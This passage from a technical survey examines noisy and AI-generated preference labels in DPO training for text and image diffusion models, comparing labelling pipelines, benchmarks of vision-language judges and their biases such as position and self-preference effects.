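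They then trained summarisation models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their method won 72.5% of comparisons with Dr. DPO, 65.0% with robust DPO and 63.5% with conservative DPO. After training on HH, it performed only about as well as those three on general instructions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to label noise in HH, which their preference model does not account for. The formula treats the human label $z$ as the truth, so the method protects against a bad model of preferences but not against bad human labels. The flip corrections do roughly the reverse. Doubly robust alignment suits cases where cheap AI judgments are plentiful and a smaller number of human labels can serve as the standard.

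### Why language came first

DPO appeared in 2023 as a method for text, and conservative DPO followed later that year. Robust DPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO all date from 2024, when researchers were only beginning to test label noise in image preference learning. The reasons for this order are mostly inferred, and some of the likely ones are better supported than others.

The simplest explanation is that a robust correction needs an existing loss to modify. DPO worked on text from the start, but diffusion models lack exact likelihoods, a documented obstacle to using DPO on them until Diffusion-DPO adapted it. The theory also relies on these likelihoods. Chowdhury and colleagues state their bounds for generators with explicit log-probabilities, and the doubly robust estimate contains the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$.

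This explains the lack of proofs for images better than the lack of experiments. Conservative and robust DPO only change the target label, so anyone with a working Diffusion-DPO program could have added either in one line. Methods that use each pair's logit to assess it, such as ROPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO, would be harder to apply. In Diffusion-DPO the logit depends on a random timestep and random Gaussian noise, so whether a pair looks plausible or suspicious can change from one draw to the next.

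Language researchers also adopted AI feedback early. UltraFeedback, a set of answers scored by AI, is a standard training set in this literature, used in the papers on ROPO, PLC-DPO and GAPO. *ROPO* cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models supplied them. The earliest robust methods, however, were designed for noisy preferences in general, not specifically for AI labels. The experiments on robust DPO and Dr. DPO used human labels from HH and labels from a sentiment classifier, which were treated as ground truth.

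Text experiments are easy to run, which probably helped. A test on film reviews needs only a small model, a thousand training steps and a free classifier as the ground truth, and GPT-4 can judge conversations. The main advantages over images are that training takes less compute and that the ground truth can be correct by definition. Swapping the labels of image pairs is just as easy, and PickScore can grade the results, but no classifier can define which of two pictures is better in the way that one can define whether a review is positive.

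Image researchers may also have felt less need for robust methods. By the end of 2023 they had PickScore, ImageReward and the second Human Preference Score, each trained on more than 100,000 human comparisons, and could score new images without a general-purpose AI. This is the most speculative of the explanations, because language researchers also had large human datasets (HH alone holds about 170,000 conversations) and still worked on label noise.

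## AI labels enter image generation without error correction, 2023 to 2025

A reward model that scores single images can also label pairs by preferring the image with the higher score. Bram Wallace and colleagues tried this in the Diffusion-DPO paper of November 2023, in addition to training on human labels. The AI labellers they proposed included PickScore, HPSv2 (the reward model that came with the HPDv2 dataset), and plain CLIP, which had not been trained on preferences. The loss stays the same and only the source of the target label $z$ changes. This label is exactly 0 or 1, even when the two scores nearly tie.

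### Reward models and general models as labellers

A reward model's labels derive from human labels. HPSv2 starts from the same version of CLIP as PickScore, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). The LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates an image from 1 to 10 without reading the prompt, also relies on human-labelled data. Fitting a model such as PickScore to hundreds of thousands of human choices smooths over individual mistakes, but it preserves whatever Pick-a-Pic's users favour as a group. When PickScore labels pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the same community's choices are used twice, which Pham and colleagues call "double-dipping".

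General vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision judge images by written instructions, so a developer can ask for any criterion. But these models are not built from collections of image preferences, so the developer has to check separately whether their judgments match what people would have chosen.

One experiment shows what happens when a reward model replaces people and nothing else changes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on the first 100,000 rows of Pick-a-Pic v2, once with the human labels and once with labels from ImageReward. The images were the same in both runs. The scores are averages over 500 test prompts:

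| Labels used for training | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.33 | 0.173 | 5.949 | 0.2622 |
| Human | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.044 | 0.2650 |
| ImageReward | 20.45 | 0.391 | 6.097 | 0.2645 |

Each set of labels produces the larger gain on the metric closest to it. Training on ImageReward's labels raises the ImageReward score twice as much as training on human labels does. The human labels come from the same community as PickScore's training data, and they raise PickScore nearly three times as much as ImageReward's labels do. Each set does better on one of the two remaining metrics. On this evidence, a reward model's labels are about as useful as human ones, and which look better depends on the metric.

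### VisionPrefer: GPT-4 Vision as the annotator

In 2023, one team used vision-language models to check whether images matched their prompts, for example in the number of objects. Wu, Huang and Wei thought the team had run too few experiments to support a conclusion, and noted that it had left out qualities such as fidelity. In April 2024, their paper *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* reported a large-scale test of a general model as a labeller.

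Their dataset, VisionPrefer, begins with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.5 million that users had written. GPT-4 rewrote many of them in plainer words, because 28.5% of the originals contained the word "artstation" and about 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. For each prompt, the team generated four images with models picked at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal and Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4 Vision then rated the four images from 1 to 5, with a short reason for each rating. It did so in a separate request for each of four aspects:

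- prompt-following, meaning that the right objects appear with the right attributes and relations
- aesthetics, such as sharpness, exposure and composition
- fidelity, meaning that things have their proper shape, such as five fingers on a hand
- harmlessness, meaning the absence of violence, pornography and similar content

Wu and colleagues rank the images by the average of their four ratings, and a ranking of four images yields up to six pairs. They report 1.2 million choices over 179,000 prompts, but these figures are approximate, since elsewhere they give 613,000 prompts. The labeling time they report is also inconsistent. Rating 179,000 prompts on four aspects requires 716,000 requests, which would take about 36 days at their stated rate of 20,000 a day, but they report about 15 days.

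Averaging gives every aspect the same weight, so two extra points for aesthetics offset a rating two points lower for following the prompt. GPT-4 Vision gave most images the top rating for fidelity and for harmlessness, so these ratings are usually equal within a pair and seldom affect which image is preferred.

Wu and colleagues checked their labeller, GPT-4 Vision, against human labels on pairs from HPD and from ImageReward's dataset. It matched the human label about 70% of the time, more often than Google's Gemini Pro Vision and much more often than the open model LLaVA. They note that qualified human annotators agree with one another 65.3% of the time on ImageReward's data and 78.1% on HPD, and conclude that GPT-4 Vision is as reliable as a person. That seems fair for ImageReward's data, but on HPD an agreement rate of 70% would be about eight points below the human rate.

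A deeper problem with the comparison is that an agreement rate shows how many errors there are, but not what kind. GPT-4 Vision labelled all of VisionPrefer's pairs, so no other annotators' tastes offset its systematic errors. Wu and colleagues found that it was more accurate and more consistent when they lowered its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its answers. This is good practice, but it removes only the random errors.

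They then trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the AI labels alone, using the same architecture as ImageReward. The table gives the share of human choices that each model predicts correctly on three test sets. The last column is the harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to the lowest figure.

| Model | ImageReward's test set | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 57.1 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
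| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| VP-Score | 66.3 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 70.5 |

This is a strong result, and stronger than the averages suggest, because VP-Score did not learn from any of the test sets' annotators. PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 on HPDv2, but each learned from the same pool of annotators who labeled that test set. If the model with this advantage is excluded from each test set, VP-Score is first on ImageReward's and within half a point of first on the other two. GPT-4 Vision's labels evidently reflect most of the preferences that the human datasets share. VP-Score still gets a third or a fifth of the pairs wrong, depending on the test set, and we cannot tell from the accuracies whether those pairs share some feature.

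### Training a generator on VisionPrefer

For the direct test, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on VisionPrefer and on three human datasets with D3PO, a relative of DPO for diffusion models from the same month as Diffusion-DPO. Human raters compared each result with the original model:

| Training data | DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward's prompts | HPDv2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
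| ImageReward's dataset | 54.3% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| HPD | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| VisionPrefer | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |

VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic perform about equally well. They never differ by more than 1.2 percentage points, and each percentage has a standard error of two to three points because it is based on a few hundred comparisons. This is an impressive result for 15 (or 36) days of automatic labelling.

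This result is weaker evidence about the labels themselves. VisionPrefer has its own prompts and images, and a quarter of the images come from Stable Diffusion XL, a much better generator than the one being trained. Better images could make up for worse labels. The win rates also apparently reflect selection as well as training. Wu and colleagues describe a procedure in which each generator made 64 images per prompt and a reward model picked the best three for the raters.

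The clearest benefit of the AI labeller is a reduction in unsafe images, which the human datasets could hardly have offered. Wu and colleagues tuned generators with different reward models, gave them unsafe prompts, and counted how often a standard detector flagged the output. The rate was 4.4% with VP-Score, 21.1% with HPSv2 and 22.3% with PickScore. VP-Score's rate rose to 20.2% when they left the harmlessness ratings out of its training data. Two images seldom differ in their harmlessness ratings, but the ratings matter on the prompts where they do.

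### RankDPO: five reward models vote

In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) argued for the next dataset mainly on cost. They put the cost of collecting Pick-a-Pic v2 at nearly $50,000 and that of a synthetic dataset of similar size at about $200. They also noted that human labels go out of date as generators improve, because the labels are tied to particular images. They generated new images for the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 with four recent models, then used reward models to rank the four images for each prompt.

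PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1, MPS and VQAScore each compare the images in pairs. The first four predict human preferences, while VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about images to measure how well the picture fits the prompt. An image's score $\phi$ is the share of comparisons it wins against all the other images, across all five models. With three other images, each image has 15 comparisons.

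The training method, RankDPO, sums the Diffusion-DPO loss over all six pairs in a ranking and gives each pair a weight. For images $i$ and $j$ with ranks $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, where 1 is the best, the weight is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

The first factor is large when the voters clearly separate the two images, and the second is large when the pair includes a top-ranked image. If the four images win 14, 9, 6 and 1 of their 15 comparisons, the pair of best and worst images gets about 19 times the weight of the middle pair. RankDPO therefore gives less weight to close calls, where a wrong label is most likely. But if all five voters make the same mistake, $\phi$ is extreme and the mislabeled pair gets a high weight.

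Karthik and colleagues compared several sources of labels on Stable Diffusion XL. DSG measures how well images follow long prompts, by putting questions about each image to another model, and Q-Align rates visual quality:

| Training | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels on the new images | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, human labels on Pick-a-Pic's images | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
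| DPO, HPSv2.1's labels on the new images | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, five voters' labels on the new images | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, five voters | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

The generator should learn nothing from random labels, because they average to a target of one half, which is where its implied probability starts. Yet training on them raises DSG by a full point, half the gain from human labels. A difference of about a point in DSG is therefore weak evidence about label quality. Going from one voter to five raises DSG by only 0.8 and slightly lowers Q-Align, so the table hardly supports Karthik and colleagues' claim that the ensemble brings an improvement.

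The table also does not show that AI labels are better than human ones. The human labels belong to Pick-a-Pic's older, smaller images, and Karthik and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality. The VQAScore column is also partly circular, since VQAScore was one of the models that produced the AI labels. A study with 450 prompts provides better evidence for the method as a whole. People preferred RankDPO's images to those of the original model and to those of the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO.

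### Rich Preference Optimization: edit the image, then ask which is better

Zhao and colleagues, whose relabelling test appears above, objected that a reward score is a black box that gives no reason for its verdict. Their method, Rich Preference Optimization, uses vision-language models to create the second image of each pair:

1. LLaVA-Critic, an open model that specialises in evaluation, writes a critique of how an image departs from its prompt.
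2. Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, turns the critique into two or three editing instructions of at most eight words each.
3. ControlNet, an image generator that can take a picture as a guide, redraws the image from the prompt and the instructions, with the original as the guide.
4. A reward model scores the original and the edited image, and the higher score wins.

Splitting the work between two models helped. GPT-4o did worse at writing instructions when it first wrote its own critique than when it had none, and much better when it was given a critique from LLaVA-Critic.

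The fourth step is needed because the first three do not reliably improve the image. By ImageReward's scores, the edited version won only about 60% of the time. Zhao and colleagues keep the other pairs but reverse their order, so the step they call filtering corrects labels and discards nothing. The vision-language models therefore propose what to compare, and the reward model, which was trained on human preferences, supplies the label.

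Zhao and colleagues started from the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 100,000 human-labelled rows and added 100,000 of their synthetic pairs, then compared the result with a copy trained on 200,000 human-labelled rows. ImageReward rose to 0.440 with the synthetic pairs, against 0.364 with more human-labelled rows, while PickScore was practically equal at 20.75 and 20.74. With Stable Diffusion XL, the synthetic pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 and lowered PickScore from 21.92 to 21.89. The case for using the synthetic pairs to supplement human labels is modest, because the largest gain is on the reward model that Zhao and colleagues used to check the edits, and no human raters took part. They did not test the pairs as a replacement for human labels.

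### What averaging and voting can and cannot fix

To limit label errors, VisionPrefer averages scores for four aspects, RankDPO polls five models and gives less weight to close calls, and Rich Preference Optimization has a second kind of model check the first. These measures work against errors that are independent. If five labellers are each wrong on 30% of pairs, a majority vote is wrong on only 16% when their errors are independent, but still on 30% when they are all wrong on the same pairs.

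RankDPO's voters are probably closer to the second case. Four of them learned from human choices about generated images, and PickScore and HPSv2 share a starting model. VisionPrefer's four ratings all come from GPT-4 Vision, so a bias toward some style could raise several of them at once.

None of the pipelines estimates, inside the training loss, how often or on which images the labels are wrong. They still train every pair towards a target of 0 or 1, as if the winner were certain, and RankDPO's weights change only how much each pair counts. Wu and colleagues had measured how often GPT-4 Vision disagrees with human labels, which could have supplied the flip rate that conservative and robust DPO, both available by then, need. At a flip rate of 0.3, robust DPO would have used targets of 1.75 and −0.75. This correction would have been crude, because it assumes random flips and because some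 of the 30% are pairs on which people also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues had human and ImageReward labels for the same 100,000 rows, enough to find where the two disagree, but used them only to train separate generators.

### Who first used multimodal models to label pairs for DPO?

GPT-4 Vision supplied every label in VisionPrefer, and Wu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on those labels with a form of DPO. Their work is a counterexample to a claim made almost two years later, in February 2026, when Pham and colleagues wrote in the first version of their DeDPO paper that they knew of no earlier work using multimodal models to label pairs for DPO. DeDPO corrects AI labels with a small set of human ones.

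The other candidates qualify only in part. In Rich Preference Optimization, from March 2025, vision-language models help create the pairs, but a reward model ranks the images in each pair. In RankDPO, a question-answering model supplies one of the five votes. CLIP, which Wallace and colleagues proposed as a labeller in 2023, handles both images and text, so it counts if "multimodal" is taken in its broadest sense. Outside image generation, CLIP-DPO (2024) used CLIP to rank captions and trained vision-language models on the resulting pairs, and it mentions earlier work that used GPT-4 Vision for the ranking.

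The revised paper, now called *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, no longer makes the claim. Pham and colleagues instead distinguish their work by its setting, which combines a few human labels with many from an outside model, and by treating the AI labels as systematically biased. The new reference list includes RankDPO but not VisionPrefer or Rich Preference Optimization.

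## What AI labellers get wrong about images

How often an AI labeller's choices match people's depends on the image pairs as much as on the labeller. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL matched human labels on about 83% of pairs in a subset of Pick-a-Pic v2 and about 93% in a subset of HPDv2. Plain CLIP matched them on about 50% of pairs in the Pick-a-Pic subset, the rate expected from random guessing.

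Both subsets are probably easier than the datasets they came from. Pham and colleagues ranked each dataset's pairs with PickScore and kept the top 5,000, to get rid of ambiguous and low-quality pairs. They later repeated their training on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs drawn at random, but gave no agreement rate for those. The nearest figures for people all concern ordinary pairs:

| Who is compared | Pairs | Agreement |
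|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL and the human label | Pick-a-Pic, filtered | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL and the human label | HPDv2, filtered | 93% |
| Human guessers and the Pick-a-Pic user | Pick-a-Pic, ordinary | 68% |
| Human annotators with one another | ImageReward's dataset | 65% |
| Human annotators with one another | HPD | 78% |

The filter, rather than a real advantage, is the more likely reason that Qwen2.5-VL appears to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users far better than other people can. There is no second human opinion on the same 5,000 pairs, so it is unclear how many of the 17% that the model gets "wrong" are real errors. If people would agree with one another on 95% of the pairs, most of them are. If people would agree on only 85%, the model is about as good as a second person, and most of its apparent errors are on pairs that people also disagree about.

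CLIP's result is odd because Wu, Huang and Wei had measured it at 60.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, so the filter seems to have made the task harder for CLIP. Perhaps both images in a pair with high PickScores match the prompt, which would give CLIP, a measure of that match, little basis for choosing between them. The two teams may also have used different versions of CLIP.

### The same labeller on harder pairs

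Most benchmarks test vision-language models as judges of finished images, but the task is the same as in labelling, where the model looks at two images and picks the better one. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 deliberately hard pairs from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1. Nine vision-language models first judged every candidate pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped about half of the total because the annotators diverged widely or had no clear preference. On the rest, annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time.

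| Labeller | Agreement with people on the 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% |
| CLIP | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's agreement rate ranges from 50% to 93%, depending on the pairs. The reward models that labelled much of the data in earlier pipelines do little better than chance here. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because several of these models learned from images made by much older generators.

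The 21-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the annotators exaggerates the difference on ordinary pairs, because one filter removed pairs on which the models agreed and the other removed pairs that people found hard. The first filter ran before any person had looked at the pairs. If all nine models preferred an illustration to a photograph that people would have chosen, the filter discarded that pair as easy. Hu and colleagues concede that this filter could introduce bias, but argue that nine varied models and a high threshold keep the bias small. Still, the benchmark cannot show the errors that vision-language models share most consistently, which are the worst ones for training.

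AI labellers agree with people less often when both images in a pair come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, agreement fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Developers face this harder case when the generator they are training produces both images in each pair.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same model on each item improves accuracy. Averaged over image generation and three other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 71.3% to 72.5%, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve. If each verdict were an independent draw with a 71% chance of being right, the majority of nine would be right about 92% of the time. So nearly all of these errors are stable, meaning that the model repeats the same mistake on the same item. This result does not show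 that the mistakes follow a pattern across items, which is what a generator would learn.

### Photographs and illustrations

Pham and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL's preference for illustrations. The model favours images that match the prompt's subject and have a consistent style, and it gives little weight to prompt words for photographic detail, such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed". People accept a missing element of style if the picture looks real.

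The labeller may not always be wrong when it picks the illustration over the photograph. Pham and colleagues say that people sometimes put photorealism ahead of strict compliance with the prompt, so the AI's choice may follow the prompt more literally. It counts as an error because the aim is to learn what people prefer. Those preferences come from Pick-a-Pic's users, who are self-selected online creators, and another population might like illustrations more.

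The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the agreement rates. Pham and colleagues illustrate the pattern with example pairs but do not count how many of the mislabelled pairs fit it, so it could account for most of the 17% or for a small part.

### Taste, counting and visible defects

A broader test suggests that models which understand an image's content well can still be poor judges of how it looks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, put 23 vision-language models through SQUARE-Bench, a set of about 18,000 questions on nearly 10,000 generated images and 3,000 real ones. Fifteen trained annotators wrote the questions, and at least three others checked each one. Five outside experts took the same test as a human reference. Some of the scores, in per cent:

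| | Content overall | Counting | Aesthetics | Technical quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 26.7 | 23.1 | 48.4 | 34.7 |
| Best human expert | 80.6 | 88.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 56.1 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.7 | 73.1 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0 | 92.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.1 | 92.3 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

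All three proprietary models beat the expert on content, but none does clearly better than guessing on aesthetics. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first of the 23 on content and 17th on quality. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B beats the expert in every column. The experts' scores of around 65% on quality suggest that some of these questions are contested.

The models still differ in how well they count. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B count slightly better than the expert, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 miss about a quarter of the questions. The percentages imply only about 26 counting questions, so one answer changes a score by about four percentage points, and the ranking could easily change. A labeller that miscounts will mislabel pairs that differ in the number of objects, such as four apples versus five, mostly on prompts that name a number.

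Models may overlook defects because they rely on what objects are normally like, and SQUARE-Bench provides some evidence for this. A hand normally has five fingers, so a model that relies on this will report five where the generator drew six. Each question in the benchmark has one answer for what the image shows and another for what its prompt asked for. Although the models never saw the prompt, their accuracy was about 10 points lower on average when the two answers differed, and 89% of their wrong answers in these cases matched the prompt. The drop in accuracy is the better evidence, because many of the questions have only two options, so any wrong answer to them must match the prompt. Zhao and colleagues caution that the mismatched images may simply be harder.

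*ImagenWorld* (2026) compared ratings by people and by a vision-language model. For relevance to the prompt, the model's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.70, about as closely as people's ratings correlated with each other. The model matched people less well on visual defects. It was too lenient on unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts, which people consistently marked down. Training a generator on such labels would do little to remove these faults.

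### The order of the images

Some labels depend on the order of the images. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had vision-language models pick the best of several candidate images for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures, then repeat each choice with the candidates in a different order. A model with 4 billion parameters picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. A model with 8 billion parameters showed almost no such bias.

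Larger models do not reliably avoid position bias, though. *TASTE* (2026) tested six open models on pairs of AI-generated graphic designs that professional designers had compared. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts were based on position alone, meaning that swapping the images reversed the choice. Even for Qwen3-VL-32B, the figure was 46%. Overall accuracy was only 51% to 54%, and position bias explains most of this low accuracy. Qwen3-VL-4B chose by position on 77.5% of pairs, which makes it right half the time on those pairs when both orders are counted. It was right on 63% of the other pairs, which brings its overall accuracy to 53%, the figure *TASTE* reports.

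Position bias is the easiest of the labeller's faults to fix. If the developer shuffles the order of each pair, the resulting errors affect good and bad images alike and become random flips, which robust DPO can handle. The errors become systematic only if the order depends on what the images are, for instance if a program always shows the original image first and the edited one second.

A stricter remedy is to label each pair in both orders and keep only consistent verdicts. Seo found that this helped the 4B model a great deal, because its consistent choices were much better than random, but mostly discarded good decisions from the 8B model. The most position-biased model in *TASTE* would keep only 13% of its labels. *VisionQ* (2026), which studies models that compare the outputs of computer-vision methods, instead used training to reduce the bias. It tuned a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on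 every rotation of the answer options, which raised accuracy by 10.6 points and reduced the model's preference for the last option.

### Favouring their own family

Models may also favour their own output or that of related models. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 graded illustrated explanations of 20 school-type problems, including their own. Gemini gave its own work 88.8% and GPT-5's about 61%. GPT-5 gave its own work 81.8% and Gemini's 79.6%. Each scored its own work higher, so at least one is wrong about which is better. Their estimates of the gap differ by about 30 points, but without human grades we cannot tell how much of that difference comes from each model's error. The explanations mix text with pictures, so the bias may come from the text.

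The effect looks smaller for images alone. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to score generators that combine several reference pictures. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the judge, the same three generators stayed on top, one from OpenAI and two from Google, and only lower places changed. This is reassuring about large differences between generators, but less so about individual close pairs, where a slight preference could decide the label.

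A labeller's bias toward images from its own model family can hardly explain Qwen2.5-VL's errors in Pham and colleagues' experiments, since the images in Pick-a-Pic come from Stable Diffusion and its derivatives. The bias becomes a concern when, for example, a developer uses a Gemini model to label images from both Google's generators and competitors'.

### How the newest models do

Results for the newest models depend heavily on the question. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images get facts about the world right, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, and the model agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions and 88.1% of whole cases. Even so, a rerun with the same settings agreed on only 91.7% of the questions. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), where a Gemini model judged whether a generated image was a correct response to a request, agreement with people was 66.5%,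 compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Training a model specifically to judge also works. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge with 3 billion active parameters that scores higher on average than Gemini 3 Pro (76.3%) across the four tasks of Hu and colleagues' benchmark. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.4 points on image pairs after other researchers trained it on human preferences.

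Recent models still often fail to recognise a tie. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three vision-language models which of two images expressed a given value more strongly, or whether they were about the same. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, and the models' majority for only 5. On the other 30 pairs, where people chose an image, the models chose the same one 22 times. The models agreed with each other on 74% of comparisons, compared with 54% for people.

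The sample is small and the question isn't about quality, but the result matters for labelling because these models would give a confident 0 or 1 when people see no difference and the right target is one half. They would also tend to give the same label, so a vote among them would not help.

### What text and images have in common

Several of these faults also appear when AI models judge text. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) tested models on judging written answers about sets of pictures. GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer 85.7% of the time when the answers were shown in one order and 10.2% when the order was reversed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured its own image captions, and that models built on Qwen often favoured one another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some models strongly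 prefer the wordier of two answers that mean the same thing.

AI labellers can favour answers that contain images, much as they favour longer answers in text. Hu and colleagues had models compare answers to reasoning problems, where some answers included images and others did not. GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when the better answer contained an image, and 38.9% when it was text only. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a gap of 17.9 points.

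AI labellers make systematic errors with both text and images, so a method that corrects them could be useful in both fields. Images add difficulties of perception and style. A model can misread a text, but it receives every word exactly, whereas it may fail to see a sixth finger in an image. Stylistic biases are also harder to check in images. A developer who suspects a bias towards long answers can count words and compare the AI labels with human ones at each length. To do the same for photorealism, the developer must first think of it as a possible source of bias, then have another model or a person sort the images.

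### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose an AI labeller labels 1,000 pairs and gets 170 wrong, in line with 83% agreement. Let $x^1$ be the image people prefer in each pair, so the correct target is always 1. The trainer knows the error rate and applies robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.17, which makes the target 1.26 for a correct label and −0.26 for a wrong one. Suppose also that 170 of the pairs compare a photograph with an illustration, and people prefer the photograph each time.

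If the errors are random, about 29 of these 170 pairs have wrong labels, and their targets average out to 1. But the labeller may instead have made all its errors here, by choosing the illustration in all 170 pairs and labelling the other 830 correctly. The table compares the average targets under plain DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO:

| Average target (correct value: 1) | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
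|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, photo-illustration pairs | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Systematic errors, photo-illustration pairs | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| Systematic errors, the other 830 pairs | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Either kind of error, all 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

When the errors are systematic, robust DPO does more harm than plain DPO, which makes no correction. At the start of training, when the implied probability is 0.5, plain DPO pulls the generator towards the illustration with strength 0.50 and robust DPO with strength 0.76. Plain DPO's pull fades as the generator shifts towards illustrations, while robust DPO's never drops below 0.26. Conservative DPO did worst under random flips but does the least damage under systematic errors, because its pull vanishes once the implied probability of the photograph falls to 0.17. The average target over all 1,000 pairs is the same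 for random and systematic errors, so a trainer could not detect the systematic errors from that average or from the agreement rate.

Real labellers are rarely wrong on every pair of a kind. Suppose a labeller gets 170 of 300 photo-illustration pairs wrong. The average target for these pairs is 0.43 under plain DPO and 0.40 under robust DPO, so both teach a mild preference for illustrations. Robust DPO multiplies the average target's distance from one half by $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the assumed flip rate. This factor is about 1.5 here. The multiplication helps on kinds of pairs that the labeller usually gets right and hurts on kinds it usually gets wrong.

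The formula would still work if the trainer could give each kind of pair its own error rate. For a kind that the labeller always gets wrong, the rate is 1, and the corrected target $(z-1)/(1-2)$ equals $1-z$, which reverses the label. The formula divides by zero at a rate of one half, where the labels carry no information. But the trainer needs human labels on pairs of each kind to find these rates, and must know which kinds to tell apart.

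## The first tests of label noise in image preference learning, 2024 to 2025

The first remedies for noisy image preferences dealt with human labels. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proposed discarding almost all of them. Their method, FiFA, scores every pair in a dataset and trains with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 5,000 pairs that score highest, or 0.6% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The score is

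$$m + 0.5\,q + 0.5\log d$$

where

- $m$ is the preference margin, the absolute difference between the reward model's scores for the two images (PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 on HPDv2)
- $q$ is a rating of the prompt by GPT-3.5 from 0 to 10, with low marks for typos and repetition and a zero for sexual or otherwise unsafe content
- $d$ is the distance from the prompt to similar prompts in the dataset, which favours unusual ones

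In tests of the separate parts, the margin mattered most. Training on low-margin pairs produced the worst generator, and removing the tenth of the dataset with the highest margins before filtering also made the results much worse.

Because $m$ is an absolute value, it is the same whether PickScore scores the human-preferred image higher or lower than the other by a given amount. FiFA therefore removes ambiguous pairs, and removes wrong labels only as a side effect. Under PickScore's formula, people should agree more often when the scores are further apart, so high-margin pairs have fewer dissenting labels. The dissenting labels that remain are on clear-cut pairs, where they are most likely to be simple mistakes. Keeping the sign of the margin would have let the filter remove these too.

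The table gives PickScore and HPSv2 (multiplied by 100) on test prompts from Pick-a-Pic:

| Generator and training data | Before training | All pairs | FiFA's 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
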